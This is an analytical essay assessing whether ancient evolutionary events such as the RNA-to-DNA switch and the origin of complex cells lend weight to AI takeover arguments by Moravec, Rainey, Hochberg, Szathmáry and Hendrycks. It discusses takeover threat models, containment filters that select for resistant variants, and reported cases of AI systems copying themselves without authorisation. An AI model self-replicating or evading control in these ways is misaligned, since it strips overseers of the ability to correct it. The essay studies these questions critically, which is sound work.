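# How much weight deep-time evolutionary precedents deserve in AI takeover scenarios

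## The argument and the ancient events it relies on

A deep-time precedent is an event from the remote evolutionary past, known only by reconstruction, that someone offers as a guide to what artificial intelligence (AI) will do. One example is the origin of DNA, which now carries heredity in every cell and probably replaced an older molecule, RNA. Another is the origin of complex cells, during which one microbe came to live permanently inside another. Both happened more than 1.5 billion years ago.

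The simplest argument from such events is that something like this happened before, so it may happen with AI. Eörs Szathmáry, an evolutionary biologist who helped found the study of these events, came close to making that argument in April 2026. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research news release about a paper he wrote with two colleagues, he warned that unless people act, AI systems able to evolve may bring about a new "major transition" and "replace or at least dominate humans".

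The argument has four steps: reconstruction, classification, generalisation and transfer. Biologists work out what happened from genes, chemistry and fossils. Someone then groups the event with others that look similar, draws a regularity from the group, and applies it to humans and AI. The steps might go like this for the complex cell. A bacterium moved into another microbe, and its descendants lost the ability to live alone. Genes that joined into chromosomes and cells that joined into bodies went through something similar. So independent things that come to rely on each other tend to end up as parts of a larger whole. Humans and AI systems are coming to rely on each other, so they may end up that way too.

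Doubts about the steps compound. If, for illustration, each of the four steps had an 80 per cent chance of being sound, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were sound would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. A failed step would remove one reason to expect humans to lose control of AI, but it would not show that they will keep it. A writer can also argue directly from a single event to AI, without grouping it with other events or inferring a regularity from them, but that argument depends entirely on how closely the event resembles the case of AI.

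### Two ancient events

All known organisms consist of cells, and all cells store hereditary information in DNA, in the order of four kinds of chemical unit along a long chain. To use a gene, which is a stretch of DNA, a cell copies it into RNA, a chemically similar molecule, and in most cases then builds a protein to match the sequence. Proteins speed up the cell's chemical reactions and make up much of its structure. RNA is more fragile than DNA but more versatile, because some RNA molecules can speed up reactions themselves.

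Bacteria and archaea are two large groups of mostly single-celled organisms. They look much alike under a microscope, but their membranes differ chemically. Biologists call both groups prokaryotes because their cells lack a nucleus, the compartment that encloses the DNA in other cells. Organisms whose cells have a nucleus are called eukaryotes, and they include animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms. Nearly all eukaryotic cells also contain mitochondria, small bodies that turn the energy in food into a form the cell can use.

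According to the usual account of DNA's origin, early life had neither DNA nor modern proteins. RNA both stored hereditary information and sped up reactions, in a stage biologists call the RNA world. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* gives the likely order as RNA alone, then RNA with protein, then DNA, RNA and protein together. DNA had the advantage of stability, since water and ultraviolet light damage RNA more easily. Copying errors also limit how long an RNA genome can grow. *Integrated Symbiotic Pleiotropy*, a review of how the parts of the eukaryotic cell work together, puts that limit at roughly 30,000 units, beyond which harmful errors accumulate until the lineage collapses. The review also describes an RNA-based ancestor as the prevailing view, although researchers still disagree about how the switch to DNA happened. DNA replaced RNA as the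 main store of hereditary information, but RNA kept most of its other functions, and no cell today can make a protein without it.

Eukaryogenesis is the origin of complex cells, those with a nucleus and mitochondria, from an archaeon and at least one bacterium. It involved endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another, sometimes becoming a permanent part of it. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, identify the host as a member of the Asgard archaea, the closest known archaeal relatives of eukaryotes, and the guest as an alphaproteobacterium. They used a molecular clock, a method that converts genetic differences into time with the help of dated fossils. By their estimate, the host's lineage split from other known archaea about three billion years ago, the partnership was probably under way by about 2.2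 billion years ago, and the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes lived between 1.8 and 1.67 billion years ago. Eukaryogenesis therefore took more than a billion years. Mitochondria are what remains of the guest. They still carry some bacterial DNA but cannot live outside the cell. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, call the bacterial origin of mitochondria indisputable, while the nature of the host is still debated.

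### The 1995 list of major transitions

Both events are on the list of major evolutionary transitions in John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They use the term for a change in how biological information is stored and passed on, or in what counts as a reproducing individual. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives the list's eight entries in order.

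| Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments | Molecules that copy themselves came to share an enclosure |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Separate genes joined and began to copy together |
| RNA | DNA and protein | Storage of information separated from chemical work |
| Prokaryotes | Eukaryotes | Cells acquired a nucleus and mitochondria |
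| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | Offspring began to combine the genes of two parents |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | Multicellular life | Many cells began to reproduce as one body |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies | Some members stopped reproducing, as worker bees have |
| Primate societies | Human societies | Language began to carry information between generations |

Half of these entries belong to early evolution, where the evidence is thinnest.

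The list mixes changes in inheritance with changes in individuality. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) defends treating them as two dimensions of one theory. In a transition in individuality, independent reproducers become parts of a larger unit that selection acts on as a whole, and eukaryogenesis is a clear case. The switch from RNA to DNA mainly changed how organisms stored information and did not by itself turn separate reproducers into one. The paper also adopts a distinction between fraternal transitions, which join like units, such as the cells of a body, and egalitarian transitions, which join unlike units, such as the archaeon and the bacterium in eukaryogenesis. Any union of humans with AI would have to be egalitarian in this sense.

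Szathmáry's revised list has seven entries. It drops sex and adds the origin of plastids, the bodies in plant cells that carry out photosynthesis and that also descend from captured bacteria. The move from RNA to DNA no longer has its own entry, and the nearest one is the origin of the genetic code and of protein-making. Szathmáry adds that nobody ever claimed that all the transitions share all the same features. That position is reasonable for a biologist organising the history of life, but it is harder to defend when the list is used for forecasting, because the entries then need to share whatever feature the forecast relies on.

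Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, warns against taking "transition" to mean that the new form displaced the old, since simpler and more complex forms of life exist side by side afterwards. Bacteria and archaea survive well over a billion years after eukaryotes arose, and according to Szathmáry, the Earth can still be regarded as a habitat that they dominate. The list records new kinds of organisation, and most of its entries are not takeovers in any ordinary sense.

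### What "takeover" covers

An AI takeover is an outcome in which humans have lost decisive control over the future to AI systems, whether through force, displacement or gradual dependence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a version that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in Toronto in November 2026. In it, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a person trying to stop the US military. The definition of a takeover leaves open how the loss of control happens, and different precedents resemble different routes to it.

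One route is replacement, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs no sudden jump in ability and no plot among machines. It argues that economies and states serve human interests fairly well partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. As cheaper and better machine alternatives appear, firms and governments that keep humans in charge lose out to those that do not, and the pressure to look after people weakens. People might stay rich but lose their share of influence or, in a harsher outcome, struggle to obtain land, energy and other necessities. The origin of DNA is the natural precedent, since DNA displaced RNA from a central function. The match is imperfect because every cell still needs RNA, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans will no longer be needed.

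Humans and AI might also merge. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a society that requires every person to carry an AI device and to pass a copy of its contents to a device for each child. Each person and device would then vary, reproduce and pass on traits as a pair, so natural selection could act on the pair. The device would depend on its owner from the start, and the owner would grow more dependent on the device over time. Rainey compares this to the early stages of the eukaryotic cell. Such a merger is a takeover only if the AI half of the pair ends up in control, and the precedent doesn't establish that it would. In the eukaryotic cell, the guest lost its independence, so anyone who uses the comparison has to decide whether humans are the host or the guest.

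Policy documents most often use the third sense, loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, cases in which AI systems actively undermine it, and a slow build-up of AI influence over economies, culture and government. The term overlaps with replacement, but it mainly describes something escaping the people who made it. DNA loosely fits that description if organisms with RNA genomes made the first DNA. Transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, which Rainey (2026) discusses in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, are a closer and more recent biological parallel. Their tumour cells escaped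 the controls of the body they arose in, began to spread from animal to animal, and now evolve as separate lineages. Biologists can sample and sequence those tumours, which they cannot do with the first DNA genome.

### How evidence moves a belief

The prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before considering a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With odds in place of probabilities, the rule for combining them is a single multiplication:

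odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that the neighbours are on holiday, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then notice that the neighbours' car is not in the drive. The car would be gone nine times in ten if the neighbours were on holiday and three times in ten if they were not, because somebody would be at work or at the shops. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. At three in the morning the same person sees that the house is dark. It would be just as dark if the family were asleep, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at about 43 per cent.

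A precedent may match a story about AI in every detail and still deserve no weight, if the record of early life would look the same whether or not AI were going to take over. Nothing AI does this century can have affected what happened inside an archaeon two billion years ago. The ancient event is therefore relevant only if some general tendency, such as a tendency of dependent partners to merge, applies to both cells and AI. The generalisation and transfer steps have to establish that tendency.

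A precedent can more easily show that something is possible than that it is probable. A single well-established case, such as eukaryogenesis, is enough to prove that a free-living organism can become a permanent part of another. Estimating how probable that outcome is also requires knowing how many similar partnerships failed, and those that ended two billion years ago may have left no trace. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 separate times (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*), and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded from this that their evolution was "not at all improbable". Living eukaryotes, by contrast, all trace back to a single origin. Biologists have usually taken a single origin as a sign that the event was unlikely, but Mills and colleagues argue that other causes can produce the same pattern,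 such as an environment that long remained unsuitable.

At most, an ancient event proves that the same kind of event is possible. A bacterium becoming part of a cell shows what bacteria and cells can do, but applying this to people and software takes a further argument. Readers who had dismissed an AI takeover because they believed no form of life ever displaces or absorbs another would have to drop that objection, but those who already thought a takeover possible would learn much less.

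## Who argues from ancient evolution to AI, and how

Several writers have tried to draw conclusions about AI from ancient molecules and microbes. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, argued in the late 1980s that machines would displace genes much as genes had displaced an older material. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg compare humans and AI to the two microbes that merged to form the complex cell. Szathmáry, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels warn about AI systems that evolve by natural selection.

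All of these arguments mix different kinds of evidence. Some of their premises rely on evidence from deep time, and others on things people can observe, measure or repeat today. The rest come from theory, such as the general conditions for natural selection, or are forecasts about technology and society. A mistake about what happened two billion years ago would undermine only the premises that depend on it, so it matters how much each argument relies on those premises.

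### Genetic takeover and Moravec's machines

The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith proposed genetic takeover to solve a problem about the origin of life. DNA and RNA are complicated molecules, and it is hard to see how either could have formed before there were living things to make it. In a genetic takeover, a new hereditary material arises under the control of an older one and then replaces it. Cairns-Smith saw that the first hereditary material could therefore have been chemically unrelated to DNA and RNA. Biologists had tended to assume it was related, because every generation has to be able to read the genes it inherits.

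The online essay *Genetic Takeover* explains the mechanism. An organism keeps its hereditary information in one material and makes a second substance as part of its ordinary chemistry. Offspring inherit the second substance too, and differences in it begin to affect how well they do. Because the organism can still live without this substance, it can vary widely without killing the organism. The second substance gradually takes over functions from the first material, until the organism no longer needs that material and loses it.

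Each new component evolves in surroundings that the old system built, so it tends to do much the same job as the part it replaces. Some of the ancestors' information survives this way, without anything having to translate it into the new form. The essay compares the first material to a booster rocket, which falls away after lifting a spacecraft that could not have left the ground alone.

Cairns-Smith thought the booster was clay. Clay crystals grow, break and grow again, and in doing so they might copy the flaws in their structure. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry sketched how RNA could have begun by stabilising such crystals, though they found no convincing evidence that clay has heredity. Tyler also quotes the physicist Paul Davies in *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of passages about the theory. Davies thought the principle of genetic takeover was sound whether or not Cairns-Smith was right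 about clay.

Moravec applied the principle to machines in a talk at the first Artificial Life conference in 1987. The published version, *Human Culture* (1989), has the subtitle "A Genetic Takeover Underway", and his 1988 book *Mind Children* makes the same case. In its strongest form the argument is:

1. A hereditary material can give rise to a second one, which at first depends on it and later displaces it. (theory)
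2. This happened early in the history of life. (deep time)
3. Humans now pass on a vast and growing body of information outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. (present day)
4. Machines do more of the work of maintaining and extending that information every year. (present day)
5. Machines will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. (forecast)
6. Culture will then pass from one generation of machines to the next without needing human biology, and the new takeover will be complete.

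Moravec expected a "postbiological" world in which machines, as humanity's "artificial progeny", had taken its place. He wrote that "our DNA will find itself out of a job", but he did not mean this as a warning and denied that it amounted to oblivion. Richard Dawkins raised a similar possibility in *The Blind Watchmaker*, in a passage that Tyler reproduces, and expected computers to lead any new takeover.

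Much of this argument does not depend on whether clay ever carried genes. People do store information outside their genes, and *Genetic Takeover* gives practical reasons for preferring other media to DNA, which is slow to copy, awkward to rewrite and hard to access at a chosen point. If machines could one day run and improve themselves, culture could continue without people.

But culture could stop needing people without getting rid of them. Writing and computers have so far existed alongside DNA without removing any of it. Moravec uses the ancient takeover to show that a new hereditary system can displace the one that produced it. His choice of precedent matters because the original material vanishes completely in the hypothetical takeover from clay, but survived in the better-supported switch from RNA to DNA.

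### Rainey's scaffolds

Rainey's 2023 paper is about merger, and it begins with the puzzle of how clumps of cells first came to reproduce. Natural selection acts on things that vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. It can act on beehives, which differ from one another and produce daughter hives that resemble them, but not on loose clumps of cells. Biologists can't solve the puzzle by saying that selection favoured the clumps that reproduced best, because that assumes clumps were already reproducing.

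Rainey's answer is ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings supply what the group lacks. He describes a pond where oxygen is scarce except at the surface. Single cells settle on reeds, one to a reed, and grow into floating mats. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so the mats can differ. When a mat eventually grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat drifts over and starts a new one on the empty reed, so the surviving mat has, in effect, had offspring. Cells that grow fast but build short-lived mats now lose out to slower cells that put more into the glue holding the mat together. At first the cells have no tendency of their own to form a body, but over many rounds they may evolve one, and then they no longer need the reeds.

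To show how this could work for unlike partners, Rainey reports an experiment with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they made a red or a green fluorescent protein. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal numbers of each strain into 60 small wells, where the mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose the 30 communities closest to an even mix and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and started a new community with each sample. In a second set of communities, they picked the 30 survivors at random.

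After 35 transfers, the communities that survived by chance had all turned green, because green cells grew slightly faster. Those selected for colour were still mixed, so selection on whole communities had overcome selection among the cells inside them.

But by the end of the experiment, the two strains still did not depend on each other, and the experimenters were still choosing the winners. Rainey expects dependence to follow if selection continues. Suppose that only one in ten new communities closely resembles its parent, and then a mutant red cell interacts with green cells in a way that raises the figure to half. Communities with the mutant would soon replace the others. In computer models, interactions of this kind kept the mixture stable even after the modellers removed the scaffold. The experiment therefore supports the claim that outsiders can hold a partnership together, but only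 models support the claim that the partnership would later hold itself together.

Rainey's imagined society, where parents must pass copies of their AI devices to their children, is a scaffold too, with the law doing what the experimenters did. He thinks humans are very unlikely to merge with one another into something like a beehive, because individuals would have too much to gain by breaking the rules. Merging with AI looks much easier to him. He considers the objection that people have long depended on tools such as hammers, and replies that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, so dependence on it can grow faster. His argument is:

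1. A partnership becomes an evolutionary individual when such partnerships vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as wholes. (theory)
2. Unlike partners have formed an individual in this way, as they did in the eukaryotic cell. (deep time)
3. An outside structure can impose these properties on partners that lack them. (present day)
4. Mobile devices already influence health, the choice of partners and other things that affect how many children people have. (present day)
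5. A society could require parents to copy the contents of their AI devices for their children. (forecast)
6. Selection on the pairs would then make people and devices more dependent on each other, until the rule was no longer necessary. (theory)

Rainey's argument depends little on ancient evolution. He also mentions insects alive today that cannot do without the bacteria they inherit from their parents, and that example would stand even if biologists were badly wrong about the origin of the eukaryotic cell. Speed is a more serious problem for the argument. The bacteria in the experiment went through 35 rounds in ten weeks, whereas 35 human generations would take roughly a thousand years. Rainey expects selection to produce dependence rapidly, but if selection has to act through human births and deaths, AI technology would change beyond recognition before selection had much effect.

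### The cell as a model for humans and AI

Rainey and Hochberg's September 2025 article in PNAS relies more heavily on the eukaryotic cell and describes a different kind of AI. The opening paragraphs, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, present a system spread across the world, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function", rather than a personal device that parents copy for their children. Competition and economic pressure favour this system because it connects people and coordinates what they do. It learns from them, shapes them in return and probably modifies its own code.

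The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a news release about the article, gives the early signs that the two biologists see. AI systems already affect whom people meet, what jobs they get and what education they can reach. People train AI, and AI then changes how people behave. As they come to rely on it for memory and decisions, they may find it harder to manage without it. In the eventual merger, humans would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the information centre. The argument is:

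1. Independent units have repeatedly become parts of larger individuals that selection acts on as wholes. (deep time)
2. In the origin of the eukaryotic cell, a loose association between two microbes deepened into dependence and then into a single organism with specialised parts. (deep time)
3. People increasingly depend on AI, and each influences the other. (present day)
4. Competition will favour closer integration of AI into human societies. (forecast)
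5. Humans and AI could therefore become one evolutionary individual, with AI handling information while humans provide reproduction and energy.

The cell is this argument's only example of dependence leading to merger. Present-day evidence shows that people rely on AI, but people have relied on farming and writing for thousands of years without forming a single organism with either. The proposed division of labour also matches the cell's, in which the nucleus holds most of the genes and the mitochondria supply much of the energy.

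According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the two authors find it difficult to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, and they want people to study past transitions in order to steer this one. Hochberg does not think a merger is necessarily threatening. He points out in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology release that many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. Such organisation may not benefit the part that loses its autonomy, however.

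Rainey and Hochberg also concede that the comparison is imperfect. The archaeon and the bacterium came from separate lineages that had each long reproduced on their own, whereas people build AI.

### Parts that arise from within

Rainey took up that difference in 2026 in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, which examines whether a lineage can produce a new component from within itself and then combine with it into a new kind of individual. He calls this an autogenic transition and finds several partial precedents in biology and culture.

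| Precedent | What arises inside the lineage | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gene duplication | A spare copy of a gene | It can take on new work, but it stays part of the same organism |
| Tools and language | Things that people make or teach | They change how people live and evolve, but they depend on people to keep them going |
| Transmissible cancers | Tumour cells that escape the body's controls | They become a separate lineage that harms its hosts |
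| Microbes in the laboratory | Mutant cells that exploit a simple group | They come to found new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new bodies |

Biologists can study all of these today, which gives them an advantage over the origin of the eukaryotic cell as evidence, but none of them shows the whole event. Transmissible cancers never combine with their hosts to form a new individual. The laboratory microbes do form one, but from cells of a single kind, so this is more like the origin of a multicellular body than a union of humans with software. Tools and language are the closest match for AI, but they have not produced a new individual.

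Rainey's test is whether the combination has offspring that resemble it. He describes three ways AI could become involved. It could remain a lasting system that does not reproduce but affects which people do well. It could reproduce in its own right and enter partnerships with humans. Or parents could pass it on to their children as a regular part of development. Only the second and third could produce human–AI offspring. This creates a problem for the 2025 article, because the AI it describes does not reproduce. By the standard of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, such a system could push humans towards a transition but would not complete one unless the human–AI combination also began to reproduce.

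Businesses might get there sooner than families. Companies vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company stored its routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge in an AI system that others could copy. Each copy could recruit new staff and build a company much like the first. Competition would then favour the combinations that copied themselves most reliably, and companies would tend to hire and keep the people who complied with the AI's routines. Companies can also be founded and fail within a few years, so this version largely avoids the problem of human generation time. The full argument is:

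1. A new individual forms when a combination of parts reproduces as a whole, wherever the parts came from. (theory)
2. Lineages do generate new components from within, and some of these become lineages themselves or parts of a new life cycle. (present day)
3. Humans have generated AI, and parents already pass some of their devices, applications and subscriptions to their children. (present day)
4. Families or companies could come to reproduce together with their AI systems. (forecast)
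5. In every known transition the parts lost much of their autonomy, and in the eukaryotic cell one partner became subordinate to the other. (deep time)
6. If humans and AI became a single individual, humans could therefore end up as the subordinate part.

The ancient event matters most at the end of Rainey's argument, where he turns from merger to control. In the complex cell, the nucleus, which came from the archaeon, ended up controlling the mitochondria. Rainey warns that humans could end up "as the mitochondria", essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. In his account, control goes to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. If that is right, the outcome depends on what humans and AI can each do, which we can't infer from the fate of the bacterium that became the mitochondria.

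The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that Rainey is setting out the conditions under which biologists could recognise a transition, not predicting one.

### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more alarmed and draw on a wider range of evidence. Their April 2026 PNAS article concerns evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that copy themselves with inherited variation and so can undergo natural selection. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, humans decide which systems reproduce and what counts as success, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common whether or not anyone wants it.

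Programmers have done this kind of breeding since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by repeated variation and selection. A newer example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a software agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Müller and his colleagues see such methods as moving towards the ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, arguing that humans still set the tests.

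The classic ecosystem is Tierra, a virtual world built by the biologist Tom Ray, where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Whole Earth Redux's *The Code is Alive* describes how parasites and predators evolved there. Programs that could exploit others left more copies, so Ray did not have to write parasites or reward them. According to the abstract in The Living Library, this sort of cheating arises reliably even in very simple systems.

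Something can cause harm without being intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no mind but manipulates the mammals it infects. On this view, evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matched the full range of human abilities.

Attempts to contain such systems could make them harder to contain. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and pests evolve resistance to pesticides in the same way. Suppose a security filter deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies of a program but only 90 per cent of a rare variant. A copy of the variant is then 100 times as likely to survive each round as an ordinary copy. If the variant starts as one copy in a million, and the survivors multiply back to their old numbers between rounds, it will make up half the population after three rounds.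 A filter that deleted every copy would leave no survivors to multiply, so the three authors want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute.

They don't think breeding is safe either. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits, such as milk yield, that make no difference to whether people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and in a passage that Boudry quotes, the article warns that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". AI could also evolve faster than animals do. An animal cannot pass on what it has learned through its genes, and its lineage has to wait for useful mutations, but AI systems could inherit what earlier versions learned and improve themselves by design. The whole argument is:

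1. Anything that copies itself with inherited variation can evolve by natural selection, whatever it consists of. (theory and present day)
2. AI development is moving towards systems of this kind. (present day)
3. In open environments, selection produces cheats, parasites and manipulators, even without intelligence. (present day)
4. Imperfect control favours the variants that escape it. (present day)
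5. Breeding AI for cognitive ability will weaken human control over it. (forecast)
6. AI and humans need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later take what humans need to survive. (forecast)
7. Changes in what evolves, and in the material that carries inheritance, have transformed life before. (deep time)
8. Evolvable AI could therefore bring about a new major transition, in which it replaces or dominates humans.

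Antibiotic resistance is the strongest present-day evidence, because doctors have repeatedly watched it develop and biologists understand why. Tierra shows that parasites can evolve in software, but its programs were tiny and ran in a sealed environment. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite AI systems that have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others that made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution. It does meet one of evolution's requirements. The others are that copies differ in ways they pass on and that some of those differences help them spread.

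The danger that the three authors describe would be almost unchanged if they left out the history of major transitions. AI would still be expected to evolve resistance and compete with people for energy and materials. The history adds a sense of scale. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), an article about the paper, places evolvable AI alongside the seven or eight major transitions of the past four billion years, which makes it sound momentous. But most of those transitions were not takeovers, so the prediction that AI will replace or dominate humans has to come from the argument about selection and control.

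### Hendrycks's argument without an ancient event

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had already made a case from selection with no major transition in it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats advanced AI systems as something like living things, and compares the dangerous ones to an invasive species. Earlier accounts of AI risk often imagined one very powerful system in a leading laboratory that became dangerous because its training had gone wrong. Hendrycks thought those accounts relied on fragile mechanisms, since better training might prevent the flaw. He wanted a robust process that would push AI in a harmful direction even if no particular system had a defect. His argument can be put in five steps:

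1. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. (theory)
2. There will be many AI agents acting in the world, not just one. (forecast)
3. Companies compete, and their competition already selects among AI systems. (present day)
4. Traits that help an AI system spread will tend to become more common, including selfish ones that harm people. (theory)
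5. Humans could therefore become a second-class species.

Invasive species are also a present-day comparison. Ecologists can watch one arrive, spread and crowd out native species, and they can count the introductions that failed.

Müller and his colleagues share much of Hendrycks's reasoning and cite him to support their claim that human-controlled breeding can go wrong. Breeders can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves in tests, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. But as Boudry reads them, Hendrycks holds that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection, while Müller and his colleagues say only that AI is getting close to it.

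Hendrycks's argument depends on how AI companies and their products behave, so no discovery about clay, RNA or the first complex cells could weaken or strengthen it. If customers and regulators reward safe, obedient systems, the same selection process could make AI less selfish. Researchers can investigate whether customers and regulators reward such systems.

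## How scientists learn about an event that happened once

Moravec, Rainey and Hochberg rely partly on events that nobody saw or can repeat. A physicist can heat an iron bar repeatedly to check that it expands, but nobody can rerun the origin of the complex cell. Some scientists conclude that claims about the remote past are second-rate. Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, wrote in 2000 that such claims "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific".

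Geologists and palaeontologists test claims about events that happened once, and almost everyone accepts some of their conclusions as settled. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, the philosopher Carol Cleland (2002) argues that their method is different from an experimenter's but no worse. An experimenter tests a regularity, such as the expansion of heated iron, by repeating the conditions and changing one thing at a time. A historical scientist investigates one particular event by working backwards from its traces, which are the effects that still exist.

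Scientists start with a puzzling set of traces and propose rival explanations, each of which attributes the traces to a common cause. They then look for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a further trace that one rival explains better than the others do. A smoking gun only helps scientists judge which of the proposed explanations is best. It can't rule out one that nobody has thought of, and later evidence may overturn that judgment.

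### How geologists identified the asteroid

About 66 million years ago, most species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. Before 1980 palaeontologists took many explanations seriously, including disease, climate change, volcanoes, a nearby exploding star and an asteroid. The evidence did not strongly favour any of them. Cleland (2011) writes in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that most palaeontologists suspected they would never know which was right.

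The breakthrough came while the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying a different question, how long the thin layer of clay that marks the end of the dinosaurs' fossil record had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring the iridium in it, because dust from space delivers this rare metal at a known, steady rate. They found about 30 times as much iridium in the clay as in the limestone above and below it, far more than dust could have supplied.

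Most of the Earth's iridium sank towards the centre when the planet formed, so the crust contains very little. Many asteroids contain more, and so does the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, from which volcanoes bring up material. The iridium was therefore strong evidence against disease and the other rival explanations, but it did not show whether an asteroid or volcanoes were responsible, and huge eruptions had taken place in India at about the right time.

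In 1984 another team reported quartz grains from the same layer with a cross-hatched pattern of fractures. Only enormous pressure fractures quartz this way, and geologists knew of such grains only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. The quartz therefore favored an impact over the other remaining explanation. Most geologists were already convinced by the time they found a crater of the right size and age under the coast of Mexico. According to Cleland, failing to find a crater would have been only weak evidence against an impact, since the impact was more likely to have happened at sea, where movements of the sea floor would have destroyed the crater.

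The iridium and quartz showed that an asteroid had hit the Earth, but not that it had killed the dinosaurs. If it had, the extinctions should have been worldwide and fast. Scientists could not tell from the fossils available at the time whether the deaths had taken a few years or 10,000 or even 500,000, and some fossils suggested that the decline had begun before the impact. Palaeontologists spent the next decade collecting better evidence. Peter Ward showed that ammonites, shelled relatives of squid, continued up to the clay layer and then vanished. Other researchers found that the pollen of flowering plants stopped at the same level and that fern spores replaced it. Ferns are among the first plants to colonise devastated ground, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980. Most palaeontologists then accepted that the impact had caused the extinctions.

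### Why the past is easier to infer than the future

Historical scientists can often succeed like this because most events have many separate effects. When a baseball breaks a window, glass scatters across the room and the ball ends up on the floor. A few pieces from different places are enough to work out what happened, and many different sets of pieces would do. Hiding the accident would mean removing each piece separately, whereas preventing it would have required only one change, such as not hitting the ball.

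The philosopher David Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event's effects overdetermine it, meaning that many separate subsets of them would each be enough to infer that it happened, but its causes rarely overdetermine it. A short circuit may start a fire, but it will not burn a house down unless there is something flammable nearby and the sprinklers fail. Someone who knows only about the short circuit can't predict the fire with confidence, although an investigator can often find evidence of the short circuit in the ruins. Cleland allows that the traces may only make a past event highly probable, but this is enough to justify looking for more.

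A single event can leave more evidence than scientists need to infer that it happened. Besides iridium, the clay layer from the asteroid impact contains soot, tiny glass droplets from molten rock, and carbon molecules with gases from space trapped inside. Geologists would have had good grounds for inferring an impact even without the iridium.

Sometimes the same reasoning works for much older events. All known organisms build their proteins from roughly the same 20 amino acids, although more than 100 occur in nature, and they share a genetic code and the same four chemical units in their DNA. Chemists have shown that other sets would work. Separate origins would be very unlikely to produce the same arbitrary features, so biologists can infer that all known life descends from a last universal common ancestor, even though they have no fossil of it.

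That ancestor already had elaborate machinery for making proteins, so simpler forms of life must have come before it. In 2011 Cleland judged that scientists had not yet found sufficiently compelling traces of what those earlier forms were like. Biologists therefore know very little about the period just before the ancestor, although its existence is one of the best-supported conclusions about early life.

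### Rivals that may stay tied

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits two or more rival accounts equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. In *Scientific Knowledge of the Deep Past*, Currie and Turner distinguish cases that later evidence might settle from cases that no possible evidence could. The choice between impact and volcanism was a case of the first kind after scientists discovered the iridium and before they discovered the quartz.

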